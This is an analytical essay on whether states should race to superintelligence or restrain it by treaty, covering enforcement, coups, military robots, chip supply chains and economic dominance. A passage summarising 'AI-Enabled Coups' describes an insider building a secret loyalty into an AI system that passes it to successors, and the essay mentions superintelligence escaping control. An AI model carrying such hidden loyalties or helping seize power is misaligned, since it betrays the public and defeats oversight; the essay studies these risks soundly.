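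Rendall and colleagues make further objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. At most one side can win the race, and it might not be America. China might also start a war to prevent an American victory. Even if China didn't, America would still have to intimidate it into accepting American terms, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Their greatest worry is that superintelligence would escape control. Solving alignment would remove that worry, but the other objections would still apply.

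They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created almost all of the story that it is racing. If China is not racing, an American sprint could provoke the competition it was supposed to win. However, China's public behaviour is limited evidence of its intentions, because a government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to do so quietly.

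The promised settlement has a more basic difficulty, which scholars call a commitment problem. A bargain fails when a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep it. America would be offering to leave China's government alone when nobody could punish America for breaking its word. Some of what Amodei has written would make the promise harder to believe. He supports helping democracies' intelligence services weaken autocracies from within, and he considers the view that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Those positions may be right, but a Chinese leader who read them would be unlikely to risk the Communist Party's survival on American restraint.

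The case for a democratic lead is persuasive if some state must lead, but it doesn't show that one must. A treaty would be an attempt to prevent any state from gaining a decisive advantage, so that nobody has to depend on how the winner uses it.

### The danger of a global enforcer

Critics of global controls argue that enforcing them could give the enforcer the decisive strategic advantage they are meant to prevent. Suppose a treaty forbids superintelligence and Ardia builds it anyway. A fine would not stop Ardia, because it could pay. Stopping it by force would require an enforcer able to defeat Ardia, the strongest state in the world, and that enforcer could presumably defeat every other state as well.

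A world authority might be worse than a dominant state in some ways. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single state ruling the whole world would become a soulless despotism. People who live under a bad government today can sometimes flee abroad, get help from foreigners, or see that other countries are better run. They would have none of these options under a bad world authority. It might also claim that resistance threatened everyone's safety, and many people would believe it.

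The authority's powers might also have to grow. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors who began by checking the largest data centres might end up monitoring ordinary computers, which would require surveillance close to what Amodei fears from dictatorships.

States have refused such an authority before. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy and no state could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected America and its friends to control the body. Rendall and colleagues think proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in one international project face some of the same obstacles.

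The political scientist Daniel Deudney has spent much of his career on how to restrain both rival states and the authority above them. In a 2024 essay, Deudney and Devanshu Singh wrote that superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. They approach it through republican constitutionalism, the tradition of preventing tyranny by dividing power. In his version of that tradition, Deudney warns against both anarchy among states and hierarchy, under which nothing restrains the ruler. His remedy is a union whose members bind one another without handing all their force to the centre. His main example is the early United States, whose constitution barred the states from keeping peacetime troops without Congress's consent but let them train their own militias and appoint the officers.

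States could divide the enforcement of an AI treaty in a similar way. An inspectorate would look for violations and report them to every member. The members would vote on whether a violation had occurred, and each would then impose its own penalties, such as refusing to sell chips or chip-making machines, so no central body would need an army. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works roughly this way. Its inspectors can report a violation, but governments decide how to respond.

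Dividing power makes both abuse and enforcement harder. If a treaty has five members and any three can vote to penalise a state, three hostile members could turn the treaty against the other two. Requiring four votes makes this more difficult, but a cheat would then need only one ally to escape punishment. No voting rule removes both dangers, and powerful states are likely to demand a veto, which would protect the countries most able to cheat.

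How strong the enforcer must be depends mostly on when it acts. Stopping a state from building superintelligence requires inspections, control over chips and perhaps the ability to destroy a data centre. Several states could supply all of these with their current forces. Controlling a state that already has superintelligence probably requires another superintelligence. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a late treaty, or to a single international project that builds superintelligence itself, than to limits that take effect early. If states did build one together, they could try to make it refuse major orders that several governments had not approved, though they would need the same protection against retraining as Ardia's courts.

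### The sceptics and the four points in dispute

Sceptics think both camps are preparing for a race no country can win outright. Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over much of the work people do without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order or giving one country weapons that defeat all the others. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. If the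 sceptics are right, neither winning the race nor preventing a winner justifies great sacrifices.

These disagreements come down largely to four points of fact and strategy:

1. Whether a state with obedient AI still needs soldiers, workers and allies. If it does, people inside a leading democracy and countries outside it can still restrain its government, and the coalition argument becomes much safer.
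2. Whether a lead in AI grows or leaks away. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead that lasts long enough to force a settlement, while sceptics expect copying, spying and shortages of physical resources to shrink it.
3. Whether nuclear weapons would still protect weaker states. If they would, even a very rich and advanced country could not dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival, and there would be less need for a powerful global enforcer.
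4. Whether rivals would restrain themselves, bargain or attack as one state pulled ahead. Aschenbrenner needs China to accept defeat without starting a war, and supporters of a treaty need both countries to keep their promises when cheating might win them the world.

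## Does a state with obedient AI still need soldiers, workers and allies?

In late 2026, every state still needs soldiers, workers and allies. Robots carry supplies and some weapons to the front, but people control and repair them. AI does a growing share of office work, but governments still rely largely on taxes on people's wages. No country can make the most advanced chips alone. Obedient AI could eventually replace most soldiers and workers, but it would probably replace allies last, because allies supply land, minerals and factories as well as labour.

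Soldiers, workers and allies can each restrain what a government does at home or abroad. Soldiers who won't fire on their fellow citizens may well fire on foreigners, yet writers on AI and power often use evidence about domestic restraints to predict what a state could do to other states.

### Soldiers who refuse orders

Some attempts to seize power have failed because soldiers would not fight for them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted the Alpha commando unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 to keep Algeria French, President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, and many conscripts stopped obeying the generals.

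Refusing an order stops it only if enough people refuse. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders led the army into the city.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight each other. That would explain why plotters often rush to take over the radio station. If Singh is right, conscience may not be the main reason coups fail. Obedient machines would have no scruples and would not need to guess what other units were going to do.

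In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a few people seize a state. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to one person. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone, and the system could pass that loyalty on to its successors. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup, hack into military systems or design new weapons.

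A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If a coup needs 100 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.6%. If it needs only five people, the chance is about 77%.

Nobody has attempted a coup with an army of loyal machines, so there is no data on how often one would succeed. The argument that one could succeed assumes that machines control enough of an army's weapons and that one person can command the machines, but not that the machines are superintelligent.

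### Mass armies and political rights

Another argument is that governments needed millions of people to fight the world wars, so they had to offer something in return. Swedish campaigners for universal suffrage used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun", and Britain, Germany and the United States extended the vote to women during or soon after the First World War. If robots did the fighting, governments might have less reason to respect the rights that people won in this way.

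Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied why mass armies grew and then shrank, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible, because an army of a million would previously have soon run out of local food and starved. Army sizes rose after 1859, when railways first played a major part in combat, and fell after 1970, as cruise missiles began to allow precise strikes from far away. The French Revolution, which many historians treat as the turning point, made little difference to army size across the thirteen countries.

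The evidence about railways is stronger than the evidence about missiles. Onorato and colleagues had reason to think that governments did not usually build more railways because they expected a war, but they could not make a similar argument about missiles, which some states might have bought because they already wanted smaller armies.

These findings concern the size of armies. The study cites earlier research, some of it by Scheve and Stasavage themselves, that connects mass warfare with progressive taxes and the welfare state, but it doesn't test whether armies produced democracy. Mass armies also began to decline about half a century ago, and the established democracies did not take the vote away from people they stopped conscripting. The loss of mass armies is therefore a weak reason to expect people to lose their rights. Losing the remaining professional soldiers might matter more,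 because they can still refuse to take part in a coup.

Soldiers restrain a government less in foreign wars than at home. Soviet commandos refused to storm the parliament in Moscow in 1991, but Soviet troops had fought in Afghanistan for most of the 1980s. Soldiers' deaths may restrain a democracy more than their disobedience does. The political scientist John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold. An Ardian president who sent only robots to Belmark would avoid much of that pressure.

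### How many soldiers an occupation needs

If Ardia defeated Belmark's army, it would still have to control Belmark's people. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) compares the number of soldiers and police with the population in past operations to keep order. The often-quoted figure of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants comes from two British campaigns. In Malaya in 1952, Britain and its local partners had more than 111,000 soldiers and police for 5.5 million people, and in Northern Ireland, Britain kept about 32,000 for 1.6 million.

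At that ratio, holding a country with roughly China's population of 1.4 billion would take 28 million troops, more than twenty times the number of Americans on active duty. If only a third of the force could be in the country at once, while the others rested or trained, the occupier would need 84 million. Quinlivan concluded that some countries have too many people for outsiders to stabilise.

He presented his figures as an illustration, not a proof, and other occupations used far fewer people. In their zone of Germany after the Second World War, the Americans planned for one constable per 450 people, or 2.2 per 1,000. At that ratio, a population of 1.4 billion would require about 3.1 million constables. But Germany had surrendered, and the constables faced little armed resistance. In India's Punjab, a harsh campaign against Sikh militants used 5.7 per 1,000, which would be about 8 million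 for the same population.

The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Quinlivan used his rule to estimate that the country would require 500,000 foreign troops. The United States and its allies sent far fewer, and a long insurgency followed. This is consistent with the rule, although the occupiers also made political mistakes that more soldiers might not have fixed.

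A competing analysis by the Dupuy Institute covered 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and found that outcomes closely followed the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, though some won with fewer. If 500,000 people in a country of 1.4 billion took up arms, a ratio of ten to one would mean 5 million troops instead of 28 million. The two methods are both reasonable but give very different answers, so the 28 million figure is only a rough indication of scale.

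Robots could reduce the number further. A guard post that needs three soldiers working eight-hour shifts might need one robot, plus some time for charging and repairs. Ardia could then replace 28 million soldiers with around 9 million robots, which need no leave and have no families at home. AI could also search phone records and camera footage to find insurgents early, which would matter a great deal if the Dupuy Institute is right.

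An occupier with robots might also need fewer local collaborators. In Malaya, police and special constables, many of them local, made up nearly two-thirds of the security forces, and Britain also had a Home Guard of about 210,000. An occupier that relies on local people has to offer them something and worry about their loyalty. That bargaining has protected conquered people even when the conqueror's own soldiers were obedient, and machines could free Ardia from much of it.

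However, the difficulty of occupying Belmark protects it only against conquest. If Ardia could disarm Belmark or threaten its government into obedience, Belmark's own police would keep order and Ardia might not need any soldiers there.

### Military autonomy in late 2026

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence of how far robots have replaced soldiers. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed 25,143 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that one regiment uses them for up to 90% of its deliveries. The robots often fail, but armies can tolerate losing them. When a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, the Russians destroyed six robots sent to rescue him before a seventh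 brought him back.

Robots do much less of the fighting on the ground. In one Ukrainian brigade Bidochko describes, combat makes up only 2% of ground-robot tasks. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it attacked Russian targets. The gun had AI-assisted targeting, but a person operated it remotely. Ukraine later sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, Axe reports (*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026). He expects Ukraine to try again because it is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

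An army that relies on robots must keep replacing them. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count is only 3,213 since 2022. But if Russia did return to using soldiers for supply runs, it could do so because it still had drivers. A state that had dismissed its soldiers would be in more trouble if its robot factories stopped.

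The United States is reorganising its forces around similar machines. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a Pentagon memo (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon wants Congress to pass legislation for it, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

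The plan still involves many people. Vincent quotes Hegseth as wanting career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", by which he means human specialists. An operator at a screen can refuse an order just as a driver can. The danger grows as each operator controls more machines, because a government then needs fewer people to cooperate.

Official descriptions make it hard to tell how close an army is to that point. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, and governments have only begun to negotiate rules for such weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. To assess the balance of power, it would be more useful to know how many people could stop an operation by refusing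 to take part.

### Workers, taxes and oil

Workers restrain a government because it needs their taxes and they can go on strike. Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. A strike can threaten even a government that has other sources of money. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers shut down most of the country's oil production, which helped bring down the Shah.

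Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), divides the people a ruler might have to please into two groups. The "selectorate" is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Suppose Ardia's president has $100 billion to spend. That is enough to give each member of a 100-person coalition $1 billion, but only $10,000 each if the coalition has 10 million members. With the larger coalition, the president may win more support by spending the money on hospitals and roads that everyone uses.

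If AI replaced soldiers, tax collectors and police, it could shrink the coalition a president needs to stay in power. Rewarding the few people who control the machines might then be enough. But this would happen only if the replaced people also lost their political power. Elections can keep the coalition large even when the government no longer needs the voters' work.

The theory's account of incentives is more convincing than its statistical evidence. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the original tests did not properly separate the size of the winning coalition from other features of democracy. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared.

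Oil states are the closest existing comparison to a government funded by income from AI. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that greater dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Hadshar makes the comparison in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, suggesting that a government that got its revenue from the AI sector might stop caring about citizens whose taxes it no longer needed.

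In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the evidence. Poor, undemocratic countries may depend heavily on oil because they never developed other industries, so comparing them with rich democracies can be misleading. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the 19th century, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began mostly in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies.

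Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The evidence therefore supports the narrower worry that independent income helps rulers who already face weak restraints. AI could be worse than oil, because Iran's government still needed people to run its wells, while an automated economy might have nobody who could shut it down.

Qureshi asks Hadshar why people in a democracy would give up rights they had fought for. Hadshar doesn't expect them to lose the vote, but she imagines elections in which candidates compete to offer the best handouts while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and influences what people believe. This is plausible, but it depends on voters accepting the arrangement. A country that taxed its AI companies and divided the money among its citizens could have both generous handouts and a government that still feared losing elections.

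The need for workers has already started to shrink in some jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, the test covers only work that people can do on a computer, and a state also needs people to repair power lines and unload ships.

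American workers are also receiving a smaller share of the country's income. In *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), the International Business Times reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which could make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share was falling gradually long before modern AI, so AI can't explain the whole decline. Workers still earn about half of the country's income, which is an enormous tax base, so no American government could ignore them.

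Workers sometimes restrain their government's actions abroad too. In May 1920, London dockers refused to load weapons onto the *Jolly George*, a ship bound for Poland, which was fighting Soviet Russia. Such cases are rare, and workers in arms factories have often supported their country's wars. An automated economy would therefore weaken people's protection from their own government more clearly than it would weaken a foreign rival's protection from that government.

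### Allies and the chip supply chain

A state's dependence on other countries restrains its dominance abroad more directly. Ardia may need an ally's ports and airfields to reach Belmark. The United States has missile-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, and although AI can analyse radar data, it can't replace the territory where the radars stand. American partners also share intelligence that American satellites might miss.

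An ally's refusal to help may make a war harder without preventing it. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. The United States invaded anyway, mainly from Kuwait. An ally can stop a war only if the state has no good alternative to its help, and long-range drones could provide more alternatives.

Alternatives are especially scarce in the production of advanced AI chips. The main suppliers are spread across several countries:

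| What Ardia would need | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Chip designs and design software | United States, with some widely used processor designs from Britain |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | Netherlands, using German mirrors and lasers and American components |
| Other chip-making equipment | United States, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Silicon wafers and specialised chemicals | Japan is the largest supplier of many of them |
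| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | Taiwan, with smaller production in South Korea and the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | South Korea and the United States |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China |

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors. If Ardia were the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle slow its AI programme or, as Forethought suggests, demand access to its AI. But both countries also depend on the United States. ASML needs American components, and the US government has used its influence to keep the company from selling these machines to China. A small ally that threatened the United States could lose its industry, and perhaps its military protection.

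Rivals have leverage too. The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, but in 2025 it still had to bargain with China, its main competitor. That October, China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States cut some tariffs and paused an expansion of its own export controls.

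This leverage is strongest before a state has the chips it needs. Suppose Ardia has a million advanced chips and expects to buy another million in the next year. If its suppliers cut it off, it will end the year with half as many chips as it planned. But if better software doubles what each chip can do every three months, Ardia's total capability will still grow sixteenfold over the year, compared with thirty-two-fold without the cut-off. A cut-off would therefore restrain Ardia much less in an intelligence explosion driven by software than in one that needed new chips.

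AI has not yet ended leading states' dependence on foreign chip suppliers. The United States is producing more advanced chips at home, and China is trying to build the whole chip supply chain itself, but factories take years to build and even longer to run well. Better AI might shorten that time by designing equipment and training robots to operate it. Until then, suppliers have some power over a leading state if they act together and early enough.

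### Whether deployed AI would obey

Obedient AI would do whatever its controller wanted, but some developers try to make systems that refuse certain orders. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its general-access Claude models, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic gives the order. The constitution says that such seizures have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to act as one of those "many hands". It compares Claude's refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters.

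If Claude refused to help with a coup, that would restore some of the protection that people lose when machines replace soldiers. But Claude's constitution tells it not to undermine appropriate human oversight, so Claude can refuse but should not sabotage an effort to retrain it. Whoever gained control of the training could therefore remove the refusal. The constitution also allows for different rules in specialised models, which might include models for an army.

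The word "illegitimate" matters even more for other countries. The constitution judges legitimacy partly by whether people gain power through a fair process and remain accountable to courts, elections and a free press. An Ardian president who cancelled an election would fail that test, but one who won an election, got the legislature's approval and then used AI to dominate Belmark might pass much of it, even though nobody in Belmark had a vote.

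Proposals for law-following AI have a similar weakness. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws. They warn that governments could otherwise use "AI henchmen" for crimes that human officials would refuse to commit. They think legal limits are especially important for agents that exercise government power. Such an agent might refuse to arrest opposition legislators but still attack Belmark if Ardia's own law allowed it.

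The agent would also need someone to tell it what the law was. If it accepted legal advice only from the president's lawyers, the president could get a convenient opinion. If it waited for a court to rule, an enemy might destroy it first. Ardia could let commanders respond to an attack immediately but require approval from several branches of government before starting a war. That would make it harder for Ardia to launch a surprise attack without leaving the country defenceless.

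The US government has resisted letting companies set such limits. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand while the case continued.

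The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the country defends itself. But its demand shows how little protection a developer's rules provide when the government is the customer. Anthropic could refuse to sell, but the government could punish it and buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and said its contract included similar limits.

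A law would be harder for a president to remove than a company's policy. But Ardia's legislature could repeal its laws, so Belmark could not rely on them. Belmark would want Ardia to accept limits on its military AI in a treaty and let inspectors check the systems Ardia actually used.

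## Can a lead in AI grow into economic dominance?

A state that relies on foreign factories and minerals today might need them much less if its own economy became many times larger than everyone else's. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson explores how the country with the best AI might reach that size peacefully. He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow all the others, but only if it worked hard to stop them from copying its technology.

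### Why the larger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries' output has grown exponentially, doubling roughly every 30 years. If all economies grow at the same rate, their shares of the total stay the same. Suppose Ardia and its partners produce 60 units a year, Belmark and its partners produce 40, and both sides grow by 3% a year. After 24 years they produce about 122 and 81, so Ardia's side still has 60% of the total.

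Under superexponential growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson expects this if AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A rich country can't quickly turn its wealth into more workers today, but with such technology it could immediately buy robots and chips to do the work. Their output would pay for more robots and chips. Some of these AI workers would also do research, and their inventions would speed up the next round of growth.

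Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's output at the start, *t* is the time in years, and *k* is a constant that determines how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 1/1200, Ardia's side starts out growing at 5% a year and Belmark's at 3.3%:

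| Years | Ardia's side | Belmark's side | Ardia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives Ardia's side infinite output in year 20, so it must stop applying before then, when growth runs into shortages of energy, materials or new ideas. How dominant Ardia becomes depends on how fast it is growing at that point. Davidson estimates output would have to double every couple of years for one side to end up with nearly everything. He thinks technology near its limits might allow output to double in weeks.

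Belmark's side takes ten years to reach the 60 units that Ardia's side had at the start, and it stays exactly ten years behind from then on. A ten-year lead is a far greater advantage when economies double every few months than when they grow by 3% a year.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each side as a closed economy, but countries that trade with one another grow together. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading while other countries continued to trade among themselves, the United States would be the smaller side. With the same value of *k*, an economy of 75 would reach 1,200 after 15 years, while an economy of 25 would reach 36, or 3% of the total. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others and still outgrow them.

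He thinks the leader in AI might achieve economic dominance. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of world output. A similar rise would take China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with less than a tenth of the world economy.

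A bloc of allies is a more realistic candidate. Davidson's rough shares are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, which is barely enough. If Australia stayed out to protect its iron ore exports to China, the bloc's share would fall to 49%.

Even a bloc with half of world output would find it expensive to stop trading, because no country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on several countries. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others afterwards. If its economy doubled every year, it would return to its old size in about 19 months. A credible threat to stop trading might also win it better terms of trade without an actual break. Davidson thinks a gradual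 separation is more plausible than a sudden one.

But the damage might not be equal. If Ardia's side fell from 60 to 20 because it could no longer get chip-making machines, and Belmark's side fell only from 40 to 20, the two would be level. The leader's suppliers therefore have some bargaining power just when it wants to leave them behind. They could also wait a few months and sell to its closest competitor.

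### Copying, selling and spying

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can copy it, which is usually easier. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting existing technologies. Competitors can train their own AI on the answers of any model a company sells access to. They can also buy a robot and take it apart, and it is hard to see how any government could keep every copy of a mass-produced robot out of foreign hands.

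The leader's own companies would spread much of the technology for profit. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct German workers in German factories, for example, because both sides would earn a lot from it. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The first advanced robots would then be spread across many countries, and each generation could build the next in the same country.

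To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales and accept that some of their customers would turn to Chinese AI instead. It would also have to make Americans poorer in the short run, and exclude friendly democracies, to gain a larger share later. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this now. He thinks a group that had seized power in a coup might try, or that America and its allies might do it to authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on chip exports. An allied effort is easier to imagine, but it would be fragile because the allies produce only a narrow majority of world output.

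One reader replied that copying would matter much less during an intelligence explosion. Thousands of employees at a human-staffed laboratory could leak its secrets or work for a foreign government, but if AI did all the work, hardly anyone would be left to do either. Obedient copies of the AI would not defect, and better AI would make the computers harder to break into. People would still need months to take apart and copy a new machine, even if its designers had already moved on to the next one.

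Davidson agreed that spying would fall sharply and that hacking would probably fall too, but he thought both account for only a small part of diffusion. Companies reveal much more by selling products and publishing results, and they would have reasons to keep doing both. He also pointed out that other countries would have their own AI. If AI makes inventing something 100 times faster, it should also speed up working out how someone else's invention was made.

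Suppose Ardia's technology advances at 100 times the ordinary pace, and Belmark's engineers need six months to copy a new robot. By the time they finish, Ardia has made 50 years of progress at the ordinary pace, and the copy is useless. If Belmark has AI that does the same job 50 times faster, the copy takes less than four days and is only about one year of ordinary progress out of date. Belmark would still be behind, but it would be able to compete.

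So the objection's strength depends mainly on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead in a very fast explosion might leave them too far behind to copy anything in time. However, a software-driven explosion must slow down eventually. If building the factories and robots then took many more years, the followers could get equally good AI before the leader became economically dominant. A short lead is therefore most dangerous if industry can expand almost as quickly as software improves.

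### The fear of being next

A bloc that shut out the rest of the world would also set a precedent for some of its members to shut out the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

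Davidson gives several reasons why they might take it anyway. Some people accept such risks, as coup plotters do, and AI might help the members make promises they couldn't break. He finds two other reasons more persuasive. A shared belief in democracy might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

The point about governments is convincing, but it applies only to a country acting alone. The United States would produce 25 of the allied bloc's 50.5 points, so once the rest of the world no longer mattered, it would need only slightly more growth to outgrow its partners as well. Shared ideals might reassure Japan or France, but both countries would rely on American goodwill, much like the countries they had helped to exclude.

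### Locking in a lead with resources from space

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might expand its economy enormously without taking anything from another country's territory.

It is unclear whether claiming new resources would make the leader more dominant or only keep it dominant. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw what was happening and hurried to claim their own. It would get far more than its share only if arriving first had large advantages, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

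A temporary lead could still become permanent if states claim resources in proportion to their economic output. Suppose Ardia reaches 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once technology approaches its limits, Belmark can catch up and Ardia's share will fall. But if Ardia has already taken 90% of the solar system's usable energy and materials, Belmark would have only the remaining tenth, even with equal technology.

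Other countries would have more reason to object to this than to ordinary growth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though it is less clear about materials that a company extracts there. The argument also depends on a space industry that does not exist yet, and rivals could watch Ardia build it. The argument gives countries more reason to agree on rules for space early than to expect any one of them to own the solar system soon.

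### How fast ideas become factories

Everything so far assumes that growth can become very fast. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up much. One common reason for doubt is that a few slow steps can hold back everything else. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If AI did 90% of the work on every product instantly and at no cost, but people still had to do the other 10% at their old speed, output could rise at most tenfold. After that, growth would depend on speeding up the remaining 10%.

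Davidson avoids this limit by assuming that machines can do all physical and mental work. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what AGI could do, and economists who assume excellent software but human builders are analyzing a different scenario. Even with full automation, land, energy and testing time would still limit growth, though it may go much further before reaching those limits.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks organisations would cause the main delay. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he supposes that AGI finds a brilliant way to make swarms of drones work together. People would still have to make many small decisions to build the factories and set up production, and the armed forces would have to make many more to turn the drones into something they can use. The people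 involved want different things and keep information to themselves, and Fearon argues that no amount of intelligence removes those problems entirely. He suspects that the country that best reorganises its defence industry will gain the most, and this may not be the country with the cleverest AI.

Such delays would probably help followers. If Ardia's AI designs a weapon in a week instead of two years, but building and introducing it still takes three years, the whole process shrinks only from five years to three. Belmark then has three years to see what is coming and respond.

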